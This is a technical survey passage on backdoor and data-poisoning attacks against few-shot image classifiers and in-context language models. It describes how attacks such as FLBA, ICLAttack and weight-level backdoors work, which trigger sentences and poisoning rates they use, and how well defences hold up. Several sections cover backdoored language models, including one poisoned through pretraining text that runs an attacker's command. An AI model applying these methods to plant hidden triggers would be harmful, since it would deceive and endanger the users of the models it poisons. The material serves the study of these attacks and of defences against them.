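Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, study an attacker who can't alter meta-training but supplies the victim's support set. The attacker knows both the learning method and the pre-trained network that computes features.

Standard backdoor attacks do poorly on small support sets. They usually put a patch on a few training images and give those images the target label. In an ordinary dataset that might affect under 10% of the images, but with five photographs per class, altering one in each class already affects 20%. The model then tends to learn either the patch or the real classes, but not both. The patched images also lie close to clean ones in the pre-trained feature space, so the model can't learn to separate them from a handful of examples. A biologist looking through 25 photographs will also probably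 spot a robin labelled as a wren, or a repeated bright square.

FLBA, the attack from Liu's group, gets around this in two steps. It first designs the patch, a 16 × 16 square in an 84 × 84 image, so that adding it to any photograph moves the photograph's features as far as possible. The attacker then changes every support photograph by at most 8/255 per pixel, without adding the patch to any of them. These changes pull the features of target-class photographs towards those of patched images and push the features of all other photographs away from them. A further loss term keeps each photograph's features close to the originals, to protect clean accuracy. All the labels stay correct.

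A prototypical network with two features shows why both movements help. Suppose clean wrens sit at (0, 0) and clean robins at (10, 0), and the patch adds 10 to the second feature of any bird. The attacker moves the wren prototype to (0, 4) and the robin prototype to (10, −4). Clean birds are still nearest to their own prototypes. A patched robin lies at (10, 10), and its squared distance is 136 to the wren prototype and 196 to the robin prototype, so the network classifies it as a wren. If the attacker had moved only the wren prototype, the squared distance to the robin prototype would be 100, and the attack would fail. In the experiments, the success rate was 54.0% when only the target class was altered, 73.8% when only the other classes were altered, and 89.1% when both were altered.

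The main results are for 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. Baseline++ is a method that trains a new final layer on top of fixed features.

| Learner | Accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy after FLBA | FLBA success rate | Best earlier attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 71.4% | 65.5% | 89.1% | 69.8% |
| MAML | 65.2% | 63.6% | 81.2% | 77.1% |
| Prototypical network | 69.9% | 61.6% | 60.1% | 21.1% |

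Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 8.3 points, a loss that a user with 25 photographs would struggle to detect. FLBA's advantage over earlier attacks is smaller for learners that train on the support set. The best earlier attack on Baseline++ kept almost the same clean accuracy as FLBA, 65.3%, but it needed wrong labels. Against prototypical networks, every earlier attack did no better than guessing, probably because these networks average the photographs in each class, so a mislabelled photograph shifts the whole prototype and gives the patch no separate influence.

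The success rates may also be slightly inflated. Models with clean support sets scored between 17% and 19%, but a model with 71.4% accuracy should assign only about 7% of the other classes' images to any one wrong class. The rates therefore probably include images that truly belong to the target class. If so, excluding those images would lower the 89.1% to about 86%, and the 60.1% for prototypical networks to about 50%.

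FLBA had a success rate of 77.1% with a single photograph per class. It also remained effective after further clean training. The rate was still above 80% after ten epochs on the clean version of the support set, and 77.5% after ten epochs on images from another dataset. Larger pre-trained networks did not protect against the attack, which had success rates of 81.8% to 99.9% on four CLIP image encoders.

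The attack works much less well when the attacker doesn't know which network the victim uses. When the attacker prepared the photographs on one network and the victim used another, the success rate averaged about 20%, which is no better than guessing. Optimising the photographs against several networks at once raised it to just over 40%. Liu, Jia and colleagues also altered all 25 photographs, so these figures are weak evidence of how the attack would perform if the attacker controlled only a few.

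### Backdoors in the weights of in-context learners

For a language model, the worked examples in the prompt are the support set, so an attacker can again plant a backdoor in either the weights or the support set. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, put it in the weights. Their attacker picks a trigger word and a target task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For every reasonable prompt, the altered model must give the target answer on triggered inputs, be at least as accurate as the original on clean inputs, and do no worse on other tasks.

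The backdoor has to work for "every reasonable prompt", and the labels can change from prompt to prompt, just as the classes change from task to task in few-shot learning. One user asks for "Positive" or "Negative", another for "good" or "bad", and a third for a number of stars. The attacker therefore has to tie the trigger to a negative judgement rather than to a particular word.

The attacker fine-tunes a public model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples in one prompt format, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, using prompts with four examples. For film reviews, the largest model gave the target answer to essentially all triggered inputs, up from 3% before the attack, and was still 91% accurate. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on each of the 12 prompt formats that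 the attacker hadn't used. The most accurate prompts were also among the most vulnerable, so a user who tunes a prompt for accuracy is likely to pick one on which the backdoor works well.

Other targets were harder. For a 14-class task, the success rate was 2% in the smallest model, 9% in the middle one and 81% in the largest. The third condition was often not met either. Planting the film-review backdoor in the largest model cut its German-to-English score from about 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

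Adaptation through the prompt can weaken such a backdoor. Adding the trigger to the worked examples while keeping their labels correct lowered the success rate, because the examples then showed that the trigger means nothing. The drop was smaller in larger models, and a user would have to know the trigger to write such examples. Changing the weights worked better. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text, compared with 400,000 steps of pre-training, the success rate in the middle-sized model fell from 97% to between 6% and 37%, depending on the text. The rate for the original model was 6%.

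In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) attacked a vision transformer that learns in context. The model receives an example input image, the matching output image and a new input, and fills in the missing output. Depending on the example, it may outline objects, remove rain or brighten a dark scene. The attacker fine-tunes the model on data that pairs new inputs containing a green square with solid green outputs.

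The model outputs images, so Abad and colleagues measure how far output quality falls, not how often the model gives a target label. When they poisoned the task of labelling every object in a scene, the trigger cut the quality score on that task from 0.49 to 0.05. For the task of brightening dark scenes, poisoning 121 of about 191,000 images was enough to lower one quality measure by 42%.

This attack was meant to affect only one task, but the trigger also cut the model's score from 0.73 to 0.02 on a task it had never trained on, outlining a single object. The backdoor apparently spread through features that related tasks share. A second version deliberately poisons two tasks so that the trigger also works on tasks the attacker never touched. An attacker may or may not, therefore, control which of an in-context learner's tasks the trigger affects. Kandpal's conditions test other tasks only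 with clean inputs, so they don't check whether the trigger works on those tasks.

Fine-tuning was a much weaker remedy than in Kandpal's study. At best it reduced the damage on the target task from about 90% to 73%. The two studies used different models, data and poisoning methods, so neither result should be read as a general rule. Attackers can also plan for later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes methods that align the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, so that a training step that lowers one loss tends to lower the other. According to *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), one earlier attack uses meta-learning to find weights whose backdoor becomes active only after the user fine-tunes the model. A test of θ for triggers would then find nothing, and the user would have to test φ. In a larger and more recent test,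 *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a language model's pre-training text. After entirely clean later training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, behaved normally on clean prompts but ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 92% of triggered prompts.

### Backdoors in the demonstrations

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, plant the backdoor in the prompt's worked examples without changing the model's weights. Their method, ICLAttack, assumes that the attacker builds the prompt and users only submit queries. For film reviews, the attacker adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to some of the negative examples and keeps all labels correct, so, as with FLBA, a reader would find no mislabelled examples. The model learns to associate the sentence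 with a negative verdict and gives that verdict to any review that contains it. In a variant, the trigger is the wording of the prompt around the review, which the attacker also controls, so the user's text needs no change.

On OPT models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, the average success rate over three datasets was 95.0%, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about two points of normal. On a Falcon model with 180 billion parameters, the two variants succeeded 87% and 81% of the time. Success depended heavily on the position of the trigger sentence. In one OPT model, the rate was 99.8% with the trigger at the end of each example and query, 36% at the beginning and 20% at a random position. The main results tables don't include a success rate for the same trigger with clean examples, so it isn't clear how much the trigger affects the model's answers without any poisoning.

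ICLAttack needs no access to the model's weights, so it can be used on models that are available only as a paid service. Like any support-set attack, though, it affects only the users of the corrupted prompt.

Clean examples should dilute this kind of backdoor, and Ren and colleagues give a formula for how fast. They assume that the model weighs two readings of the prompt, the real task and the attacker's rule. If R is the probability of the real task divided by the probability of the attacker's rule, given the examples, the attack succeeds with a probability of at most 1/(1 + R). Each clean example multiplies R by some factor above one, and each poisoned example by a factor below one. Suppose the two readings start out equally likely, a clean example multiplies R by 1.5, and a poisoned one divides it by 4. With three of each, the attack succeeds at most 95% of the time. With three poisoned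 and 11 clean examples, the limit is about 43%. The formula assumes that each reading produces its own answer with certainty and that the two probabilities are independent, so it shows the direction of the effect better than it predicts rates.

Their defence adds clean examples to the suspect prompt. Half resemble the poisoned ones, and the other half are examples the model already labels correctly with high confidence. Across 11 open models, it did 26 points better on average than earlier defences. However, a user with enough trusted examples to outweigh the poisoned ones could often use the trusted ones alone. The defence is most useful when somebody else controls part of the prompt and the user can add to it but not remove anything.

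## Setting what the attacker may change

FLBA altered all 25 support photographs very slightly, while ICLAttack added a whole sentence to a few worked examples. Both attacks did serious damage, but they need different access, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other. They therefore have different permitted sets B(·). Each set represents the changes the experimenter thinks a real attacker could make, so each of its limits needs a reason.

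### Few changes as well as small ones

A change to a single image is "unnoticeable" roughly when a person looking at the image sees nothing odd, and researchers approximate this with the pixel limit ε. Xu and colleagues argue that the word needs a new meaning when the input is a set, because each altered photograph gives the victim another chance to discover the attack. They therefore also limit the number of altered photographs, k.

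Suppose the biologist picks five of the 25 photographs at random and asks the photographers to compare them with the original files. If the attacker altered one photograph, this check has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance of finding at least one rises to 37% if the attacker altered two photographs, 71% for five and 94% for ten. A smaller ε doesn't lower these chances, because any change makes a file differ from its original. It helps the attacker only if someone checks the photographs by eye, since a person looking through all 25 would spot one garish image but might miss 25 faint changes.

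Neither limit covers how the photographs relate to each other. The poisoned classes that Tan's group studied were suspicious only because the network's representations of their images were too similar. If the victim might check for this, the definition also needs to limit that similarity.

The value of ε also depends on the data. Xu's group used 8/255 for colour photographs and 0.3, almost ten times as much, for Omniglot's handwritten characters. A change of 0.3 would probably be visible as grey smudges but leave the character readable, so that limit preserves the image's meaning more than its appearance.

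Another option is to limit the average change. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) lets an adversary change a fraction of the samples arbitrarily and the rest by a limited amount on average. An average limit is looser than the same limit on each photograph, because one photograph in 25 can change 25 times as much if the others don't change. Allowing arbitrary changes to some photographs and limiting the average change to the rest might suit a support set in which a stranger replaced one photograph and image compression slightly changed the others.

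### What one photograph is worth

A budget of k = 1 is hard to interpret without N and K. One photograph is 4% of the support set and 20% of its class in a 5-way 5-shot task, but 20% of the support set and its entire class in a 5-way 1-shot task.

The accuracies below are for Xu's attack on MAML with one adaptation step, in 5-way 5-shot tasks.

| Photographs altered | Share of support set | Share of one class, if all are in it | Accuracy, miniImageNet | Accuracy, Omniglot |
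|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 63.3% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 48.2% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 40% | 42.6% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 25.6% | 77.8% |
| 10 | 40% | two whole classes | 16.2% | 61.4% |

The last row is weak evidence about an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because ten altered images out of 25 are more than a few. Altering the first image lowered accuracy by 15 points on miniImageNet but by only three on Omniglot, even though ε was larger on Omniglot, so the attacker's budget alone doesn't predict the damage.

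Theory also suggests that small support sets are a difficult case. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, study an attacker who knows which test example the learner will face. They prove that learning remains possible if the share of the training set the attacker can change shrinks toward zero as the set grows. If that share stays fixed, the attacker can defeat any learner on some problems, including certain linear ones. These results concern large samples, but in a 25-photograph task, changing a single photograph already alters 4% of the set.

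How the changes may be spread across classes also matters. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) distinguishes an attacker who may poison up to T support examples in total from one who may poison up to T in each class. With five classes, the second attacker can poison up to 5T examples, so if T = 2, the limit is ten photographs instead of two.

Three changes to one class can be more dangerous to that class than ten changes spread evenly across all of them. If the attacker changes two photographs in each class, 40% of the support set is corrupt, but every class keeps a clean majority. If the attacker instead changes three of the five wren photographs, most of the wrens are corrupt, although only 12% of the support set is. A defence that relies on a clean majority in each class would survive the first attack but could fail under the second.

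### Labels and the number of shots

For ordinary training, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounded attacker who may modify up to n examples, changing the features of each by at most ε and its label by at most ν. Setting ν = 0 gives a clean-label attack, and setting ε = 0 gives a label-flipping attack. The paper's stronger attacker may replace up to n examples with any points in a bounded domain, which for photographs could be the set of all valid images.

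Few-shot definitions often also require every class to keep exactly K examples. Wang, Zou and Jia justify this by pointing out that the user chooses the support set and can choose the same number of examples for each class.

Under this rule, an attacker who flips labels must change at least two. If the attacker relabels only one wren photograph as a robin, the biologist has four wrens and six robins and can see that something is wrong. To keep five of each, the attacker must also relabel a robin as a wren. This swap may do less damage than the single change. Suppose a prototypical network places the wrens at 0 and the robins at 10. Relabelling one wren moves the robin prototype to 8.3 and the boundary from 5 to about 4.2. The swap moves the prototypes to 2 and 8, which leaves the boundary at 5.

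If the attacker may replace images arbitrarily and every class must keep K examples, being allowed to change labels gives the attacker no extra power against a model that ignores the order of the examples. An attacker who removes two wrens and one robin must put back two examples labelled wren and one labelled robin. The attacker could get the same set by replacing the three images and keeping their labels. Being allowed to change labels matters when ε limits changes to the images or when the number of shots can vary.

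An attacker who can add only correctly labelled examples can still cause errors. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study this kind of attacker in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*. Suppose a learner must find which numbers between 0 and 1 are positive, knowing only that the positives form an interval, possibly an empty one. In fact, all the numbers are negative. One learner always guesses the longest interval that contains no negative example. To make it misclassify a chosen number, the attacker adds true negatives elsewhere until the gap around that number is the longest. This works for any number not already in the training data. A learner that guesses the shortest interval consistent with the data avoids the problem, so what a clean-label attacker can achieve depends heavily on the learner.

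### Adding, removing and reordering

An attacker who uploads photographs to a shared collection can add examples but usually can't edit other people's. Gao and colleagues therefore define four attackers who each make one kind of change, either replacing, relabeling, adding or removing up to b examples, and a fifth who may remove up to b and then add up to b. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar division and notes that the limits on adding and removing can differ.

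The choice affects even a simple learner. An added sixth wren photograph has a weight of one sixth in the wren prototype, whereas a replacement for one of the original five has one fifth. An attacker who may add any number of photographs can push the influence of the clean ones towards zero. An attacker who may remove five can delete the wren class, which the fixed-shot rule forbids.

Researchers on point clouds, which are sets of points that describe a three-dimensional shape, face the same counting problem. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, measure the distance between two sets as

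d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|.

Adding, deleting or modifying one point gives a distance of 1. A distance of at most b allows up to b removals and b additions, so the sets within distance b are exactly those that Gao's fifth attacker can produce.

A modification counts as one change, but it is equivalent to a deletion plus an addition. Zhang's defence divides the points into groups, classifies each group and takes a vote. Adding a point affects one group, while modifying a point can affect two. If the winning label leads by 20 votes and wins ties, the defence tolerates ten additions but only five modifications. A certified number is therefore incomplete without the operation it counts.

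The permitted set can also include reorderings of the examples. Gao's replacing attacker may put the examples in any order, even when b = 0, while Sosnin's attacker must leave each corrupted example in the position of the one it replaces. This difference has no effect on prototypical networks but may matter for a model such as SNAIL.

### Normal behaviour elsewhere

The limits so far restrict the data, but an experimenter can also restrict the attack's effect, for example by permitting S′ only if accuracy on the other four species falls by at most two points. Backdoor definitions often handle this with the weight λ. Unlike a fixed limit, a weight lets the attacker accept worse behaviour elsewhere in exchange for more damage to the target.

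A limit of this kind depends on which learner is attacked. The same altered photographs may preserve accuracy on the other species in a prototypical network but sharply reduce it in MAML, so the same stated budget permits different changes against the two learners.

Whether an attacker needs such restraint depends on how well the victim can measure accuracy. If the biologist tests a model with 70% accuracy on 25 more photographs, the standard error is about nine points, which is larger than the drop in accuracy that FLBA caused for any learner in its main tests. A company with thousands of labelled test images would easily notice such a drop.

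### Which permitted sets contain which

If everything in B₁(S) is also in B₂(S), then

max over S′ in B₁(S) of the loss ≤ max over S′ in B₂(S) of the loss.

An attack that succeeds under the smaller set therefore succeeds under the larger one. A guarantee for the larger set also holds for the smaller one, since if no member of B₂(S) can change a prediction, no member of B₁(S) can change it either. Both statements assume the same victim, objective, knowledge and order of moves.

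| Smaller permitted set | Larger permitted set |
|---|---|
| alter k photographs by at most ε each, labels correct | replace k photographs with any images |
| relabel b photographs | replace b photographs and their labels |
| replace b photographs | remove up to b and add up to b |
| add up to b, or remove up to b | remove up to b and add up to b |
| replace T photographs anywhere | replace T photographs in every class |
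| replace T photographs in every class of a 5-way task | replace 5T photographs anywhere |
| replace k photographs with genuine ones of the same class | replace k photographs with any images |
| any of these, while other classes stay accurate | the same changes without that condition |

For T = 2, a guarantee against two changes in every class also covers two changes anywhere, but not three changes in one class. A guarantee against ten changes anywhere covers all three cases.

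For many pairs of sets of allowed changes, neither set contains the other. An attacker who may change each of 25 photographs by at most 8/255 cannot replace one outright, and an attacker who may replace only one photograph cannot change all 25. A guarantee against two replaced photographs therefore does not cover FLBA, which changes all 25.

The ordering applies to the best possible attack in each set, which a real search may not find. Experimenters can easily detect some of these failures, because a search that does less damage with a larger budget has missed attacks that the smaller budget already allowed.

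Sosnin and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the corruption, the training steps and the test into one optimisation problem and solving it exactly. The solution is the worst permitted dataset, so no permitted attack can cause a higher loss. Their method assumes a known starting point and a fixed order of examples, which fits MAML's short adaptation from θ unusually well. However, they solved the problem exactly only for small linear models, and few-shot image networks are far larger.

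### A fraction of tasks is a different unit

Kong and colleagues use α for a fraction of meta-training tasks. Corrupting 4% of those tasks can't be compared directly with altering one photograph in 25, although both are 4% budgets. Corrupting the tasks leaves the other 96% intact and the victim's own photographs clean, whereas altering the photograph leaves the model only 24 clean ones from which to learn these particular birds.

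Even within meta-training, a limit on the attacker can count either corrupted tasks or corrupted photographs. With 10,000 practice tasks of 25 support photographs each, an attacker could corrupt 10,000 photographs by altering every photograph in 400 tasks or one photograph in every task.

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) analyses a simpler version of the first case, in which many sources each supply a batch of K samples from the same distribution and a fraction ε of the sources are malicious. The best possible error is of order ε/√K. By contrast, *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) notes that if an adversary can corrupt a fraction β of the data, an error of at least β is unavoidable. If ε and β are both 4% and each batch has 25 samples, these errors are 0.8% and 4%, ignoring constants.

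The batches help because an honest batch of 25 varies by chance by only about 1/√25, or 20%. A malicious batch that deviates much more than that is easy to identify, so each one can do only limited harm. But if every batch contains one bad sample, no batch stands out. The advantage is probably smaller in meta-learning, because practice tasks differ on purpose, which makes a corrupted task harder to recognise than a corrupted batch.

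To compare the two stages, an experimenter should compare the loss on the victim's queries after adaptation and report each budget in its own units. α may also need to be divided further. For example, Kong's group lets the adversary control a separate fraction of each of three task collections, because the learner uses each collection for a different step.

### Who supplies the photographs

The source of the support set best shows which limits are realistic. Wang, Zou and Jia give the example of a user who downloads a few images per class from the internet. An attacker who uploads a new photograph has no original to stay close to, so a pixel limit makes little sense. A limit on the number of images is more realistic, perhaps with a requirement that labels look correct, since the user will probably glance at each image. If the user finds each species on a different website, an attacker who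 runs one site can reach only one class. If one site supplies all five species, a limit of T changes in each class is more sensible.

A pixel limit is realistic when the attacker can alter photographs that the biologist has already seen, for instance on a shared drive. Label changes are realistic when someone other than the biologist does the labelling. A limit that allows only additions suits an open collection where contributors can't edit each other's work.

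An attacker may be unable to poison a small support set from a trusted source, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This could be the case if a trusted person takes or picks all 25 photographs. Large meta-training collections are harder to protect this way, because one person can't check 250,000 photographs.

### Choosing only among genuine photographs

Under the strictest limit on content, the attacker can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled photographs the model adapts to. The attacker's budget is then the size of the pool of candidate photographs. With 400 candidates for each of five classes and five shots per class, there are about 4 × 10⁵⁴ possible support sets.

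Agarwal and colleagues ran their greedy search on pools of this size for six meta-learners and three image datasets, using 200 further images per class as queries. The search changes one support image at a time and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest accuracy. To find the best set, it keeps the candidate that gives the highest accuracy instead.

The table shows three of the learners on CIFAR-FS, a dataset of small colour images, with five classes per task.

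| Learner | Images per class | Worst set found | Average of random sets | Best set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1 | 5.9% | 56.5% | 80.0% |
| MAML | 5 | 13.9% | 70.5% | 85.2% |
| MAML | 10 | 26.3% | 70.9% | 85.8% |
| Prototypical network | 1 | 5.1% | 63.8% | 84.9% |
| Prototypical network | 5 | 18.3% | 80.1% | 90.4% |
| Prototypical network | 10 | 27.3% | 83.0% | 91.4% |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 1 | 5.3% | 70.8% | 87.7% |
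| MetaOptNet-SVM | 5 | 14.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 10 | 22.2% | 87.1% | 93.6% |

With one or five images per class, accuracy on the worst sets was below random guessing. Ten images per class helped somewhat on CIFAR-FS, but on the other two datasets the worst 10-shot accuracy was still below 20% for every learner except MAML on miniImageNet (20.9%). These figures may slightly underestimate accuracy on new photographs, because the search chose the images using the same 1,000 queries on which accuracy was measured.

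In one CIFAR-FS task, a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy, while the worst choice of one image per class gave 2.9%. The main problem was therefore not the networks' features, which separated the classes well, but that five images were too few for the classifier to learn the boundaries between them.

Most of the harmful images looked ordinary, and they weren't labelling mistakes. In one task, 3,335 of the 3,991 support sets that the search tried gave less than 50% accuracy. That share doesn't estimate how often a randomly chosen set fails, because the search keeps its earlier bad choices while it tests new ones. Agarwal's group describes the harmful examples as not prevalent.

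As a defense, the researchers also tried meta-training on the worst support sets the search could find instead of random ones. For MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, this raised worst-case accuracy on the training tasks from 9.7% to 93.5%. On new tasks, worst-case accuracy went from 5.3% to 5.0%, so the protection did not carry over to unfamiliar classes.

Agarwal's group calls these failures "adversary-free", which is right when the support set is chosen at random. But the search solves the same problem as a support-set attack, with B(S) as the set of genuine choices. It becomes an attack when someone who wants the model to fail chooses the support set. The attacker wouldn't need gradients, only a way to test the adapted model on labelled photographs. One pass of the 5-shot search took about 18 minutes on a single GPU for MetaOptNet-SVM.

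An unlucky random choice of support set usually does less harm than an attacker's search for a bad one. *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (2022) recommends worst-case accuracy as an ordinary way to evaluate few-shot learners, even with no attacker. In one miniImageNet experiment, mean accuracy was 62.3% and the worst was 32.0%. The comparison with Agarwal's results is rough because the learners differ, but an accuracy near 5% would be a good reason to check whether an attacker chose the photographs.

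Other fields treat the same effect as sensitivity. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) shows that dropping less than 1% of the data can reverse some results from prominent economics studies. Such data could also be missing by accident, as survey answers sometimes are. Deng and colleagues analyse deliberate removal. Their attacker deletes the genuine examples that lie between the true dividing line and a slightly rotated one, so the learner can't tell which line is correct. Removing a fraction ε of the data this way causes an error of order ε.

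A trusted chooser doesn't always solve the problem, because the chooser may be a program. Active learning systems pick the examples that a person should label next, often the ones about which the model is least certain. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 study of clean-label backdoors, tested an attacker who poisons 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. It reports selection rates for poisoned images of between 0.6% and 12% under random choice, and about 81% under the uncertainty rule by the last round reported. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore influence the choice by controlling a small part of the pool, so the permitted set has to cover the pool as well as the final 25 photographs.

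## Setting what the attacker knows

Knowledge can make up for a small budget, for example when an attacker knows how a program picks photographs for labelling. A definition should therefore state what the attacker knows as exactly as it states B(·). A support-set attacker may or may not know θ, the adaptation rule A, the part of the support set that someone else controls, or the later queries.

### What replaces each missing piece

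Write P for the photographs the attacker can alter and R for the rest of the support set. An attacker who knows everything solves

max over P′ in B(P) of L(A(θ, P′ ∪ R), Q).

An attacker who lacks one of these pieces has to put something in its place. The subscript s marks such a stand-in.

| Unknown | Stand-in | What the attacker maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Future queries | a seed query set Qₛ of other examples from the same task | L(A(θ, P′ ∪ R), Qₛ) |
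| Rest of the support set | many random choices Rₛ | the average over Rₛ of L(A(θ, P′ ∪ Rₛ), Q) |
| Parameters | θₛ, from a surrogate model | L(A(θₛ, P′ ∪ R), Q) |
| Adaptation rule | another rule Aₛ | L(Aₛ(θ, P′ ∪ R), Q) |

The attacker searches for an attack using substitutes for what it cannot observe, but the victim's loss depends on the real versions. Xu's group used the clean support set as a substitute for the queries. Li's reward attacker could not observe adaptation from honest rewards, so it tried to reduce performance during training instead.

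An attacker who lacks several pieces of information can average over combinations of substitutes for them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, describes attackers who sample a substitute dataset from the same distribution, train a substitute learner, or craft the poison against several networks at once. The attacker in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) knows even less, altering ordinary training data without knowing the victim's network, training routine or learning method, and can't revise the data after releasing it.

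How much missing knowledge weakens an attack depends partly on the attacker's budget. Suppose a prototypical network places wrens around 0 on a line, with some at 3 and some at −3, and the attacker can move the wren prototype by at most 6. If the other species in the task is robins, at 10, the attacker should move the prototype to −6. The boundary then falls from 5 to 2, and the network labels the wrens at 3 as robins. If the other species is owls, at −10, the same change causes no errors on wrens, and the attacker should move the prototype to 6 instead. An attacker who can move the prototype by 14 can put it at −14 without knowing which species is the other one, because a typical wren at 0 is then closer to either robins or owls than to the wren prototype.

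In a query attack, the attacker may not know the support set. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on models that take a table of labelled rows as their context, which serves as S. The attacker had the model but prepared the altered queries with a different context, either a tenth of the victim's rows or 10,000 rows drawn from the same full dataset. On hospital records, both contexts worked about as well as the victim's own. On credit applications, the newly drawn rows worked better than the exact context, while on web addresses the exact context worked better than a tenth of it. These mostly mild effects make sense, because two samples from the same task should lead to a similar φ.

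Replacing the whole model with a surrogate is riskier for the attacker. Djilani's group also prepared altered queries on VIME, an ordinary neural network for tables, and used them against TabPFNv2, an in-context model. On credit applications, this left TabPFNv2 with 9.9% accuracy on the attacked class, close to the 9.0% left by a direct attack. On web addresses, it left 90.0%, against 25.2% for the direct attack. An attacker with no access to TabPFNv2 couldn't have told which dataset the surrogate would work on.

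### Optimising the poisoned images together

Oldewage and colleagues first studied an attacker who knows everything except the future queries. Their attack, adversarial support poisoning (ASP), solves

max over δ, with every entry of δ at most ε in size, of L(A(θ, S + δ), Qₛ),

where δ contains the changes to all the altered images and is zero for the others. At each step of projected gradient descent, the attacker computes one loss on the seed query set, follows its gradient back through adaptation to every altered image, and moves them all. The images can therefore work together, with each change taking the others into account. The biologist's attacker would need some extra labelled photographs of the same five species, which is a modest requirement.

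*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* still used this formula in 2025 to represent attacks on support sets. Like ASP, Xu's 2020 attack moves all the chosen images together through adaptation, and it predates even the 2021 workshop version of ASP, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, by Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner. The workshop version also proposed a form of adversarial training and reported that it significantly improved robustness to both poisoning and evasion. The 2022 paper's main contribution is its test of what happens when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network.

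The attacks mainly targeted Simple CNAPs, which classifies by distance to prototypes and, like CNAPs, computes scales and shifts for its feature network from the support set. The tasks came from META-DATASET, a benchmark built from ten image datasets, and from three more datasets that the researchers added. The numbers of classes and shots vary from task to task, and a support set can contain up to 500 images. Since an attacker is unlikely to control that many, Oldewage's group altered 20% of the images in each class.

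They set ε to 0.05, which is 5% of the pixel range on the paper's scale, or about 13/255. After 100 optimisation steps, they measured accuracy on up to 50 further query sets per task, none of which overlapped with the seed set.

For comparison, they used a cheaper method called the swap attack. The attacker lets the model adapt to the clean support set, makes ordinary adversarial queries against it, and then puts those images into the support set with their correct labels:

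x′ = the image in B(x) that maximises ℓ(f(x′; A(θ, S)), y), for each (x, y) in Qₛ.

Here φ stays fixed during the search, so the attacker never differentiates A. The attacker optimises each image to be misclassified itself, and any harm to later queries is a side effect.

The table shows accuracy with full knowledge of the model. The last two columns are for queries that the attacker had not used.

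| Dataset | Clean | ASP, seed queries | ASP, new queries | Swap attack, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC (ImageNet) | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

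ASP did more damage than the swap attack on all ten datasets the paper reports results for, often by a wide margin. The sketch and digit datasets were least affected.

A prototype example suggests why the swap attack is weak when it alters only a fifth of the images. Suppose again that wrens are at 0 and robins at 10, and that ordinary adversarial changes push altered wrens to 20 and altered robins to −10. With one altered image in five, the prototypes move to 4 and 6, and the boundary stays at 5. With two in five, they move to 8 and 2, changing places, so the network misclassifies every typical bird.

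### When the victim uses a different network

Next, the researchers made the poisoned images with one model, the surrogate, and used them to attack two others, the victims. The surrogate was Simple CNAPs with feature network A. Neither victim used the scales and shifts. One had the same network A, and the other had network B, which the researchers had trained similarly on the same data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the attacker altered half the support images with ε = 0.3.

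| Victim | Clean | ASP | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Network A without scales and shifts | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Network B without scales and shifts | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

The first victim uses the same feature network as the surrogate, so it differs mainly in how it adapts. That difference alone reduced ASP's damage from 51 points to 18. The second victim also has different weights, which reduced the damage to 11 points. The swap attack did about as much damage as ASP on both victims, although it doesn't take adaptation into account.

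This happened even though Oldewage's group set ε = 0.3, which on their scale lets a pixel change by 30% of its range, almost ten times as much as Xu's attack allows on colour photographs. They describe changes of this size as mostly imperceptible. When the attacker altered every support image at this ε, both attacks did transfer, leaving network B at 10.2% (ASP) and 9.0% (swap). An attacker who supplies the whole support set is therefore still dangerous to an unknown network.

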